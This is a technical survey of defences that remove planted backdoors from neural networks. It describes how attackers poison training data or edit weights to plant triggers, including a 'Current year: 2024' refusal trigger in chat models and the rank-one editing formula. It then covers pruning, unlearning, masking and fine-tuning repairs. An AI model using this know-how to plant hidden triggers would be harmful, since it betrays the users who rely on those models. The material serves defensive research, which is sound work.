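# Layer-Targeted Repair of Backdoored Neural Networks

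## Backdoors, layers and the tools of repair

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains the trigger, such as a small pattern in a picture or a phrase in a text, the network does what the attacker chose. Much of the literature calls it a Trojan. Layer-targeted repair is an attempt to remove a backdoor from a trained network. The defender works out which layers, or which parts of them, carry the planted behaviour, then changes only those parts.

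The study of backdoors took shape with *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. Training a large network could take weeks on many processors, so people paid a cloud service to do it, or downloaded a trained network and adapted it. Such users can typically check a network only by measuring its accuracy on held-back examples, and they accept it if the accuracy is high enough. A backdoored network passes this check because the held-back examples do not contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues' backdoored road-sign classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images, but it mistook stop signs with a small sticker on them for speed-limit signs.

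### How a backdoor gets in

The most common way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. For example, an attacker might target a classifier that sorts photographs into ten categories, including airplanes and frogs. The attacker pastes the same patch into the corner of a small share of the training pictures and changes their labels to "airplane". Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels, and the patch is the one thing these mislabelled pictures have in common. The finished network therefore classifies any picture with the patch as an airplane. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defence, found that attackers usually poison 1% or 5% of the training data. Some attackers leave the labels correct and alter only the pictures, which makes the poison harder to spot by eye.

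Language models can be backdoored in much the same way. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on 1,000 examples with a poisoning rate of 10%. In the poisoned examples, the phrase "Current year: 2024" came before the request, and the answer was always "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." A model trained this way gives a recipe when asked how to make scrambled eggs, but refuses if the phrase comes before the same request. Both models refused every triggered request in the test. Yu and colleagues kept the original weights frozen and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of low-rank weights added to the model.

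An attacker with access to the weights can also edit them directly, without any training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes one such method, BadEdit. It needs 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts. On two older language models, it often produced an almost perfectly reliable backdoor with a negligible loss of ordinary performance.

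### Two numbers, and why one is not enough

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the network gets right. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write the two as probabilities over a test set:

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target ]  and  clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

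Here f is the network, x an input, y its correct label, and T the operation that adds the trigger.

Suppose the test set for the airplane example has 1,000 pictures, 100 of each kind. The defender runs the network on all of them unchanged, then adds the patch to the 900 that do not show airplanes and runs the network on those again. The counts below are invented.

| Network | Clean pictures classified correctly (of 1,000) | Patched pictures classified as "airplane" (of 900) | Clean accuracy | ASR |
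|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no repair | 940 | 882 | 94% | 98% |
| After a timid repair | 935 | 855 | 93.5% | 95% |
| After a destructive repair | 100 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| After a good repair | 920 | 27 | 92% | 3% |

The destructive repair has left a network that classifies every picture as a frog. It has the best ASR in the table and is useless. Clean accuracy on its own would favour doing nothing at all. To rank repairs by a single figure, Reese and colleagues multiply the fraction of ASR removed by the fraction of accuracy kept, and call the product fidelity:

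fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

The good repair scores 0.95, the destructive one 0.11 and the timid one 0.03. Language-model tasks often have no single right label, so the metric for them replaces accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many school and professional subjects.

Many defence papers don't report both attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues found that at AI conferences about 65% of defence papers report ASR and about 48% report clean accuracy. The gap is wider at security conferences, where the figures are roughly 80% and 39%. ASR also doesn't capture everything relevant, so results need careful interpretation even when a paper reports both measures.

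### What a layer is

A neural network computes in steps, and each step is a layer. In the simplest case, which Gu and colleagues use as their starting point, layer i computes

aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

The vector aᵢ holds the layer's activations, the numbers its neurons output. The weights wᵢ and biases bᵢ are learned during training, and φ is a simple non-linear function.

In a convolutional network, long the standard design for pictures, each layer has a set of filters, small blocks of weights that it applies at every position in the picture. The outputs of one filter form a channel, which responds to one kind of pattern, such as an edge or a texture, wherever that pattern appears. Because all the neurons in a channel share the same filter, the channel is a natural unit to switch off or remove. In the airplane example, some channels would probably respond to the patch, and some later weights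 would turn that response into a high score for "airplane".

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and adds to it layer by layer. Yu and colleagues write the vector after layer i as

hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

The running sum h is the residual stream. The term aᵢ comes from the attention heads, which move information between tokens, and mᵢ comes from the feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The attention term is the sum of the heads' contributions, so an experimenter can subtract one head's contribution and leave the others unchanged. Llama-2-7B has about a thousand heads. In work on transformers, "layer" may mean a whole block, its feed-forward half, or a single matrix inside it, so it is worth checking which meaning a paper uses.

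### Assigning responsibility

Layer-wise attribution estimates how much each layer, or part of a layer, contributes to a behaviour. The methods fall into three families.

Gradient-based attribution relies on slopes. A gradient measures how much an output would change if some internal number changed very slightly, and a single backward pass through the network yields the gradients for every layer at once. Let M be the network's score for "airplane", f(x) a layer's activity on a clean picture, and f(x̃) its activity on the same picture with the patch. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the estimate of what the patch contributes through that layer:

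ΔM ≈ ∂M/∂f(x) · (f(x̃) − f(x))

This takes only two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole network, but it is a first-order approximation that treats the network as linear between the two activities. A trigger can make a large change, and the slope at the starting point may poorly predict the effect of a change that large. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from a neutral baseline, but its results depend heavily on the baseline chosen.

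Ablation tests what a part of the network does by setting its activity to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measuring how the output changes. If ASR falls sharply when a channel is set to zero, the network was using that channel for the backdoor. But the part's activity may never be zero in normal operation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that such interventions can push a model outside its natural range of activity, in which case the damage may reveal little about what the part normally does.

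Activation patching avoids some of this by copying in real activity from another run. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, describes the three runs required: one on a source input, one on a slightly different target input, and one on the target input with one piece of activity replaced by the source's. Cirillo and colleagues ran a transformer that identifies sounds on a recording of rain, replacing the output of the first feed-forward block with the output from a run on a vacuum cleaner. The vacuum-cleaner score rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the prediction flipped. Patching the second or third block also flipped the prediction, but patching any later block did not.

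Of the three methods, only ablation and activation patching test causation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) explains that when researchers call such a method causal, they usually mean that it forces a component to a value it would not have taken on that input. Computing a gradient involves no such intervention. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly recommends using gradients to find candidates quickly, then checking the best of them by exact patching. It also says that patching supports definitive causal claims, which seems too strong unless those claims specify the kind of cause and the inputs on which it was tested.

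Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish tests of sufficiency from tests of necessity. For a backdoor, copying activity from a triggered run into a clean run tests whether a part is sufficient to cause the behaviour, and copying clean activity into a triggered run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If two heads each detect the trigger and either one is enough, putting clean activity into one changes nothing because the other still causes the behaviour, so testing heads one at a time for necessity misses both. If the backdoor needs both heads, testing them one at a time for sufficiency misses both. Real models also contain backup heads that become active when another head fails, which makes the failed head look less important than it was.

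For the "Current year: 2024" backdoor, Yu and colleagues replaced the activity of single heads on clean requests with their average activity on triggered ones. Doing this to one head in the thirtieth layer of Llama raised the probability of the refusal by about 20% per token. But when they zeroed the four highest-ranking heads on triggered requests, ASR stayed at 100%, and with 32 heads zeroed it was still about 70%. The second experiment matters more for repair. Any such result also holds only for the inputs tested. Cirillo and colleagues note that a component with a strong effect on one set of inputs may have almost none on another.

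### Three kinds of repair

Purification means changing a network's weights to remove a backdoor while keeping normal behaviour. Pruning, a permanent form of ablation, does this by deleting neurons, channels or heads. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small clean dataset, and the defender can freeze most layers and train only the chosen ones. Many methods prune first, then fine-tune to recover lost accuracy.

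The third kind, weight editing, computes the change to a matrix instead of training towards it. The mathematics is the attacker's own. One can treat a matrix W in a feed-forward block as a lookup table, which receives a vector (the key) and returns another (the value). Let K_p hold the keys that triggered inputs produce and V_p the values the editor wants for them, while K_c and V_c are the keys and existing values for ordinary inputs. Yu and colleagues describe the edit as the Δ that minimises

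‖(W + Δ)K_p − V_p‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K_c − V_c‖²

and its solution is

Δ = (V_p − W K_p) K_pᵀ (K_c K_cᵀ + K_p K_pᵀ)⁻¹

The first bracket is the gap between what the matrix returns for the trigger and what the editor wants it to return. The remaining factors steer the change towards input directions that ordinary inputs seldom use. With a single trigger key, Δ is a rank-one edit, so it changes the matrix's response along only one input direction. An attacker sets V_p to the planted behaviour, and a defender who knows the trigger can reverse the edit by applying the same formula with V_p set to the ordinary output.

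Someone who downloads a backdoored network rarely has the training data or computing power to retrain all of it, and if the training data were poisoned, retraining on them puts the backdoor back. Light retraining on other data doesn't reliably remove the backdoor either. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier of US road signs to recognise Swedish ones, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. If a defender has only a few hundred clean examples and changes every weight, the network may fit those examples and lose abilities the examples don't test. Changing only a few layers limits the possible damage.

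That reasoning depends on the backdoor sitting in a few places. The backdoor signature, the measurable difference that the trigger makes to internal activity, is not always so compact, and Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that deliberately spread it over many layers. Defences often fail in any case. Abad and colleagues tested defences of all kinds on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Only one combined a low ASR with good accuracy, and it works on the data before training starts. The others left the backdoor working or ruined the classifier's accuracy. Even when the ASR is low, a backdoor that seemed to be gone can return, which is known as reactivation.

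### What the defender has to work with

Every method requires the defender to have certain things, and two methods with similar results may have very different requirements. The main requirements are as follows.

- The weights. A defender who can only send inputs to a network and read its outputs can filter suspicious inputs, but cannot prune, fine-tune or edit anything.
- The trigger, or some inputs that contain it. With it the defender can patch activations between clean and triggered runs and measure ASR directly. Attackers do not normally disclose it, so many methods try to reconstruct it or do without. Researchers who test a method know the trigger even when the method does not use it.
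- Clean data. Abad and colleagues call a small trusted set a standard assumption in the field, but consider access to the original training data unrealistic for a downloaded model. Similar data from elsewhere is easier to get, though for medical images, for instance, even that can be expensive.
- An uninfected reference copy. If the attacker started from a public model, the defender can subtract one set of weights from the other and look for anything odd in the difference. Reese and colleagues found that this made detection significantly easier. No such copy exists for a network that the attacker trained from scratch.
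- Other networks, some clean and some known to be backdoored. Tele-LoRA, a method from the TrojAI programme, learns from such a collection to generate an adapter that suppresses the backdoor in a new language model. Building a collection of large models is costly.
- Knowledge that there is a backdoor at all. Reese and colleagues hold that repair always costs some clean accuracy, so a defender who treats a healthy network makes it worse for nothing.

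## Repairing neurons anywhere in the network, without choosing a layer

A defender can try to repair a network without deciding which layer is at fault by scoring every neuron in the network on how strongly it seems to contribute to the backdoor, then removing or retraining the highest-scoring ones. Papers on this approach usually count each channel in a convolutional network as one neuron.

Poisoned training adjusts all the weights together, and an attacker who only supplies data cannot choose which layers will respond to the trigger. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, write that backdoor neurons "may appear in arbitrary intermediate layers". A defender who repairs only layer 12 when some of those neurons are in layer 7 leaves part of the backdoor in place, which may be enough for the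 trigger to still work. Ranking neurons across the whole network avoids this mistake. It also loses little when the backdoor does sit in one layer, because the worst scores should then come from that layer.

Scoring neurons also needs little data. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) count 4,810 neurons and 11 million weights in ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier. A few hundred clean pictures are therefore much more useful for choosing neurons than for adjusting every weight.

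### From dormant neurons to sensitive ones

One of the earliest defences of this type is *Fine-Pruning* (2018), by Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, the last two of whom also co-wrote *BadNets*. It uses the observation that clean and triggered pictures activate different neurons. In the airplane example, a channel that responds to the patch should be inactive on an ordinary picture. The defender runs clean pictures through the network, prunes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy begins to drop noticeably, and then fine-tunes what remains.

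Pruning and fine-tuning each make up for a weakness in the other. An attacker who expects pruning can place the backdoor in neurons that clean pictures also use, which pruning leaves in place but fine-tuning changes. Fine-tuning alone hardly changes the weights of dormant neurons, because a neuron that is silent on clean pictures receives almost no gradient from them. In most of the targeted attacks that *Fine-Pruning* covers, the combination removed the backdoor completely. The exception was an attack on a traffic-sign classifier in which any wrong answer counted as success. ASR fell there from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% when the attacker had prepared for pruning.

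However, the version of fine-pruning in BackdoorBench acts only on the last convolutional layer, not the whole network, according to *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Many later papers use BackdoorBench, a shared suite of attacks and defences, for their comparisons. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this version left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 55% across the paper's eight attacks.

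Adversarial neuron pruning, the method of Wu and Wang, scores neurons throughout the network. It relies on a defender being able to activate a backdoor by perturbing neurons' weights and biases, without knowing the trigger. For example, if a neuron's weighted input on a clean picture is 3.0 and its bias is −2.9, its output is 0.1. Raising the weights by 40% and shrinking the bias by 40% changes the output to 4.2 − 1.74 = 2.46, so the dormant neuron becomes active even though no trigger is present. When Wu and Wang searched for the most damaging perturbations of this kind in three ResNet-18 networks, the two backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one, and most of their errors were predictions of the attacker's target class.

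The method looks for a mask m, with one number between 0 and 1 for each neuron, that solves

min over m of [ α · L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b) ]

L is the average classification loss on the clean pictures, w and b are the weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by that neuron's own number. The disturbances δ and ξ range from −ε to ε. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, the second is its loss under the worst disturbance, and α sets the balance between them. If disturbing a neuron sharply raises the loss, lowering its mask value reduces the second term, so such neurons end up with low values.

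The algorithm starts with every mask at 1. In each round it draws random disturbances, moves them one step to increase the loss, and then moves the masks one step to decrease the whole objective. At the end it zeroes the weights, but not the biases, of every neuron whose mask is below a threshold. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's output to a standard range and would cancel a disturbance to the weights. In those networks the method disturbs and masks the rescaling parameters instead.

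Wu and Wang used adversarial neuron pruning, with 500 clean CIFAR-10 images and no fine-tuning, to cut the average ASR of six attacks on ResNet-18 from 97.6% to 1.2%, at a loss of 1.5 points of clean accuracy. In the same test, fine-pruning lost 2.0 points and left an average ASR of 21%. Later comparisons are less favorable. Using the same attacks and dataset for both networks, Lin and colleagues found that adversarial neuron pruning left an average ASR of 37% on a close relative of ResNet-18, but only 0.9% on VGG19-BN, an older design.

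### Trigger-activated change

Dormancy and sensitivity are both indirect signs. A more direct measure is trigger-activated change (TAC), the average difference that the trigger makes to a neuron's activation:

TAC = average over clean inputs x of [ h(T(x)) − h(x) ]

Here h is the neuron's activation, and T adds the trigger as before. Suppose a layer has four neurons, with the following invented averages.

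| Neuron | Clean pictures | Same pictures with the patch | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 2.0 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 3.1 | +3.0 |
| C | 2.4 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

TAC identifies neuron B. Fine-pruning would remove D before B, and removing D does nothing to the backdoor. If B also helped process clean inputs and had a clean activation of 2.0, fine-pruning would remove both D and A before B, and might stop before reaching B because accuracy had fallen.

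TAC measures only how much a neuron's activation changes, though researchers often use it as the ground truth for judging other scores. It involves no intervention, so a neuron could have a high TAC even if the change has no effect on later layers.

The practical obstacle is that a defender who does not know the trigger cannot compute TAC. Iwahana and colleagues estimate it instead, in the last layer before the classifier, where the effects of all earlier layers accumulate. They assume that a trigger is a small change to the picture and so makes a small change in that layer, yet one large enough to push any picture into the target class. For each class k they look for the smallest shift s that would do this:

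minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (s + x̂ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every clean picture i

The vector x̂ᵢ is the layer's activity on picture i, and w_k holds the classifier's weights for class k. This is a convex quadratic problem, which standard software solves exactly.

In the four-neuron example, suppose there are only two classes, airplane and frog, and the airplane weights minus the frog weights are (0, 2, −1, 0). Suppose also that in the picture hardest to move, the frog score exceeds the airplane score by 5. The smallest shift that closes this gap points along the weight difference, and here it is also (0, 2, −1, 0). The real TAC was (0.1, 3.0, −0.5, 0). The values differ, but in both, B has the largest magnitude and C the second largest. The defender needed no triggered picture to find this ranking.

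The defender also has to find out which class the attacker targeted. Backdoor training moves the boundary of the target class closer to ordinary pictures, so the shift for that class should be unusually short. In a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor, the target's shift was 2.35 standard deviations shorter than the average over classes, while the next shortest was only 0.44 shorter. Iwahana and colleagues set the cut-off at 2.0 standard deviations for CIFAR-10 and 3.5 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and where a class reached 2.45 even in a clean network. The method also assumes a single target class.

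To repair the network, the defender fine-tunes it to classify each clean picture correctly with and without the shift added. Across six attacks on ResNet-18, with 5% of the training data, average ASR fell from 99.7% to 2.4% on CIFAR-10, from 99.0% to 2.4% on German road signs, and from 99.8% to 0.4% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5, 0.3 and 3.3 points, respectively. The defender observes the backdoor's effect in one layer, but the repair can change weights anywhere in the network. The method doesn't identify which earlier neurons produced the shift.

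### Weight changes during unlearning

The 2024 method of Lin and colleagues scores neurons by deliberately ruining a copy of the network. They train the copy to be wrong on clean pictures until its accuracy falls to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. This is unlearning. The score of a neuron is the total change in its weights:

NWC = Σᵢ |θᵢ(unlearned) − θᵢ(backdoored)|

NWC stands for neuron weight change, and the sum runs over the neuron's individual weights. Unlearning clean pictures can expose a backdoor because the neurons it changed most were mostly the same ones that changed most when the researchers made a network unlearn triggered pictures. Their explanation is that backdoor neurons respond so strongly to the trigger that they are easy targets for change. Strengthening their response further overwhelms the responses of ordinary neurons, which quickly makes the network give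 wrong answers.

The defender then returns to the original network, takes the 15% of neurons with the highest scores, and zeroes the 70% of their weights that changed most. Zeroing only some of the weights in these neurons limits the loss of clean accuracy. When the researchers instead zeroed whole neurons until the ASR was practically zero, clean accuracy fell by 17 to 22 points, depending on the attack.

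Even the gentler version greatly reduces the network's accuracy until the defender fine-tunes it. The table covers four of the attacks on CIFAR-10. "Blended" mixes a faint second picture into the whole image, and "LF" and "SSBA" use triggers that are hard to see.

| Attack | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy and ASR after zeroing | After plain fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with a gradient penalty |
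|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 91.3% | 80.9%, 0% | 90.7%, 1.7% | 90.7%, 1.4% |
| Blended | 93.5% | 82.7%, 0% | 91.4%, 6.4% | 91.6%, 2.6% |
| LF | 93.2% | 82.4%, 0% | 91.5%, 5.6% | 91.2%, 2.6% |
| SSBA | 92.9% | 83.1%, 0% | 91.1%, 7.6% | 91.6%, 1.7% |

Zeroing removed the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by more than 10 points in three of the four cases. Plain fine-tuning recovered most of the accuracy but also brought back some of the backdoor. Neurons in backdoored networks had larger gradients than those in clean ones, so Lin and colleagues added a penalty on gradient size, which prevented most of the backdoor's return. Across all eight attacks, the complete method left an average ASR of 2.2%, with accuracy slightly above its starting level. It did less well when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training data, one of the two rates that Abad and colleagues found most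 common.

Fine-tuning after pruning can raise ASR by much more than a few points. Iwahana and colleagues also pruned neurons according to their own TAC estimate. For a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, pruning cut ASR to 38%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 100%. On road signs, fine-tuning raised it from 0.3% to 99%. On Tiny ImageNet, however, fine-tuning lowered the average ASR from 17% to 0.2%, so fine-tuning after pruning can reactivate a backdoor but does not always do so.

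The weight-change method did poorly when the same team ran it on six attacks on CIFAR-10, with an average ASR of 47% and an accuracy of 80%. Their test differed from the original in its attack code and triggers. It also used plain fine-tuning, because the penalised version had reduced accuracy too much when they tried it. Still, the gap between 2% and 47% is a reason for caution about any single paper's figures.

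A defender with no clean data cannot fine-tune, so Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, run the unlearning step on random noise with random labels and prune the highest-scoring neurons. They then match the pruned network's neurons to the original's, layer by layer, and average the two sets of weights. This dilutes the backdoor and restores some of the ability lost to pruning. On CIFAR-10, the method brought the ASR of the patch and blended attacks below 2% and reduced accuracy by less than 1.5 points. Against an attack that generates a different trigger for each picture, it brought ASR down to 0.4% but reduced accuracy by about 4 points.

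### Paired masks and logit margins

The methods so far look for neurons that serve the backdoor. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, add a check from the other side: if the defender has found the right neurons, then keeping them and removing their clean counterparts should leave a network that still has the backdoor. For every convolutional layer they learn a mask a′ and an inverse mask ā′:

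a′ = σ(k(a − ½)) + s · σ(k(½ − a))

ā′ = σ(k(½ − a)) + s · σ(k(a − ½))

With a large k, the sigmoid function σ outputs a value close to 0 or 1. Each channel has two learned numbers, a and s. When s is near 0, the masks are opposites, and a determines which one removes the channel. When s is near 1, both masks keep it. Most channels can therefore stay in a shared backbone. If the masks were fully opposite, one of them could easily remove every channel in a layer.

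Training alternates between two steps. First, the defender alters clean pictures so that the full network changes its answer and the inverse-masked network gives the same new answer. The inverse mask has removed channels that matter for ordinary classification, so the altered pictures tend to exploit the backdoor and can stand in for triggered ones. The defender then adjusts the masks so that the main masked network gives the original answers on those pictures.

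The evaluation is unusually broad, covering 288 cases across eight attacks, three datasets, three poisoning rates and four convolutional architectures (PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNetV3-Large). The table gives medians for defenders with 2, 10 or 100 clean pictures per class. Accuracy loss is a percentage of the original accuracy. FT-SAM is a fine-tuning method that prunes nothing.

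| Method | Median ASR (2 / 10 / 100 pictures) | Median accuracy loss (2 / 10 / 100 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 29.5% / 6.0% / 12.4% | 3.2% / 6.2% / 0.4% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 51.4% / 25.2% / 16.7% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Invertible masks | 5.6% / 4.7% / 4.2% | 17.3% / 9.8% / 6.5% |
| FT-SAM | 4.6% / 4.8% / 3.3% | 19.0% / 3.6% / 0% |

The invertible masks remove backdoors far more reliably than the older pruning methods. Dunnett and colleagues call the extra accuracy loss marginal, which is hard to reconcile with 17.3% against zero. With 100 pictures per class, FT-SAM is better on both measures. When data are very scarce, the masks have an advantage because they more often restore the correct label to a triggered picture, which a low ASR doesn't guarantee. In a preliminary test on a vision transformer, the method removed entries of the vectors that pass through each block.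 ASR stayed below 7% for two attacks but at 67% or more for one whose trigger varies with the picture.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, start from the network's output. A logit is the raw score that a classifier gives to a class, and a trigger works by raising the target's logit above all the others. The defence makes this harder by lowering the target's logit on clean pictures. It first identifies the target class by unlearning a small clean batch and checking which class the damaged network favours. It then trains the network with three losses:

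- Ordinary classification loss, but only on pictures from other classes, so that training does not reinforce the target.
- A penalty max(0, z_c − z_other + 3) on those same pictures, where z_c is the target's logit and z_other the highest logit among the rest. If "frog" scores 6 and "airplane" 4, the penalty is 1, and it vanishes once "airplane" is down to 3.
- A smaller penalty on any picture whose correct class does not lead its closest rival by at least 0.5, which keeps the other classes stable.

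The defender then finds the inputs to the final classifier whose weights for the target class changed most during this training, and prunes them by setting all their weights to zero. The defender keeps these weights at zero during a light round of fine-tuning, to try to prevent it from reviving the backdoor.

With a 1% clean sample, the average ASR of nine conventional attacks on ResNet-18 fell from 96.8% to 0.5% on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell by half a point. For seven attacks on ResNet-34 with ImageNet images, ASR fell from 94.2% to 0.7% and accuracy from 82.5% to 82.3%. Yang and colleagues also tested three conditional backdoors, which are difficult for the other methods because they stay inactive until someone compresses the network by rounding its weights or pruning it. Average ASR after compression fell from 99.8% to 0.7%. On a vision transformer with ImageNet images, the three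 losses reduced ASR from 99.8% to 0.9% and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

These figures are the best of any method in this group, but they only partly support the case for searching the whole network. Although the training phase can change weights in any layer, the pruning phase removes only inputs to the final classifier, a layer the defender picked in advance.

### One threshold for every layer

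Methods that rank neurons across the whole network need a cutoff for pruning. Wu and Wang apply the same threshold to every neuron's mask, whatever its layer, but the right threshold can vary between settings. When Iwahana and colleagues ran adversarial neuron pruning, they set the threshold at 0.2 for CIFAR-10, 0.4 for road signs and 0.001 for Tiny ImageNet. On ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, the method left four of six CIFAR-10 networks with a clean accuracy between 12% and 16%, barely above chance.

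*TARE* (2026), a study of the downsides of backdoor defences, found the same problem when two of eight backdoored networks collapsed under the method's original fixed threshold. It therefore uses BackdoorBench's rule, which prunes as much as possible while losing no more than two points of accuracy on the defender's own clean images. This prevents a collapse but still applies a single threshold to the whole network.

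Choosing neurons without regard to layer causes problems because layers differ in width and function. ResNet-18's layers widen from 64 channels near the input to 512 near the output, so removing 30 channels takes almost half of an early layer but only about 6% of a late one. Early channels also tend to detect edges and textures that every class relies on, so one of them may be sensitive to disturbance even if it is unrelated to a backdoor. Some scores also depend directly on width. For example, neuron weight change is summed over a neuron's weights, and a typical filter has 576 weights in the early layers of ResNet-18 and 4,608 in the last ones. If each weight changes by the same amount on average, the late neuron scores eight times as high.

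## Repairing selected layers of an image classifier

A defender can treat layers differently instead of using one threshold for the whole network, for example by resetting more of the late layers than the early ones or by editing only one layer. Earlier methods of this kind fix the treatment in advance, based on general knowledge of what early and late layers do. A 2026 method chooses the layer based on measurements of the backdoored network.

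### Fixed treatments for each layer

In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) copy the backdoored network and overwrite some of the copy's weights with random numbers. In ResNet-18, they overwrite 1% of the weights in the first layers, rising to 27% in the last two blocks, and 10% in the final classifier. They then train the copy to reproduce the original network's output probabilities on clean pictures, a process called distillation. These pictures do not contain the trigger, so the copy is never trained on the backdoor's outputs. The training needs no labels because the original network's outputs serve as the targets. With 2,500 unlabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, the average attack success rate across six attacks fell from 97.2% to 3.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.6%.

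Pang and colleagues also tried other ways of spreading the same amount of damage over the layers.

| Share of weights reset | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Growing with depth | 3.7% | 91.6% |
| Equal in every layer | 3.9% | 91.4% |
| Shrinking with depth | 2.1% | 86.3% |

The graded schedule barely beats the equal one, although the equal one had the lower attack success rate in four of the six attacks. The only choice that clearly mattered was to spare the early layers, because resetting too much of them destroys simple features that the copy cannot easily relearn from the original model's outputs.

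The only results for single-layer resets are plots of how the copy groups pictures before distillation, with no ASR values. With a patch trigger, resetting an early part of the network scrambled the clean classes but left the trigger's effect in place, while resetting a late part kept the classes and partly dispersed the triggered pictures. With a blended trigger, however, resetting the early parts broke the link to the target class. These plots are weak evidence because they also showed the equal schedule doing much worse than the graded one, a difference that almost vanished after distillation.

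The final classifier is a natural layer to target because it turns features into class scores. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that retraining it alone lowers ASR below 5% when the attacker has poisoned at least 10% of the training data, but fails completely at lower poisoning rates. The table averages results for four attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, each at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

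| What the defender retrains | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| The final classifier only | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| The whole network | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| The whole network, after resetting the classifier to random weights | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| Everything except the classifier, which stays at its random reset | 91.8% | 15.1% |

Min and colleagues attribute the failure to the features that reach the classifier. At a 10% poisoning rate, triggered pictures form a separate group, which the classifier can learn to assign to other classes. At 1%, they lie among the clean pictures of the target class. In the airplane example, the features of a frog with the patch already resemble an airplane's when they reach the last layer, so no new final weights can separate the two. The earlier layers have to change, and keeping the classifier fixed at random weights forces them to.

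Feature shift tuning gets the same pressure at a lower cost in accuracy. The defender resets the classifier's weights w, then trains the whole network to minimise

classification loss + α⟨w, w_orig⟩, with the length of w held equal to that of w_orig

The inner product ⟨w, w_orig⟩ is large when the new classifier's weights point in the same direction as the backdoored classifier's. Penalizing it pushes the new weights away from that direction, so the earlier layers must change their features to keep predictions correct. After ten passes over 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, average ASR fell from 87.8% to 0.5% and accuracy from 94.1% to 93.1%. The average covers six attacks at three poisoning rates, plus an attack designed to mix triggered and clean features. On Tiny ImageNet, using a transformer, ASR fell from 95.4% to 0.2%, but accuracy also fell, from 85.2% to 79.7%.

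The defender resets the last layer, but much of the repair happens in earlier layers. Neither method identifies where a particular backdoor is located.

### A layer as a memory

Rank-one editing treats a layer's weight matrix W as a lookup table from keys k to values v = Wk. The method came from work on image generators. Bau, Liu and colleagues (*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, 2020) wanted to change what a generator draws, for instance to stop it from putting watermarks on pictures of churches. In a convolutional layer, a key is the set of channel activations at one position in the picture, so one picture supplies many keys.

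Suppose the trained layer already stores its existing pairs as accurately as a matrix of that size can. The edit has to store one new pair, k* and v*, and disturb the old ones as little as possible:

minimise ‖V − W′K‖² subject to W′k* = v*

The columns of K and V are the old keys and values. The solution is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

The matrix C records which input directions the layer's existing keys use, and how heavily. Λ is a column vector, with one entry per output, chosen so that the edited layer maps the new key k* to the new value v*. If the layer is linear, Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). Every row of the weight change is a multiple of the same vector, C⁻¹k*, which depends on the new key and the existing keys. The new value affects only Λ.

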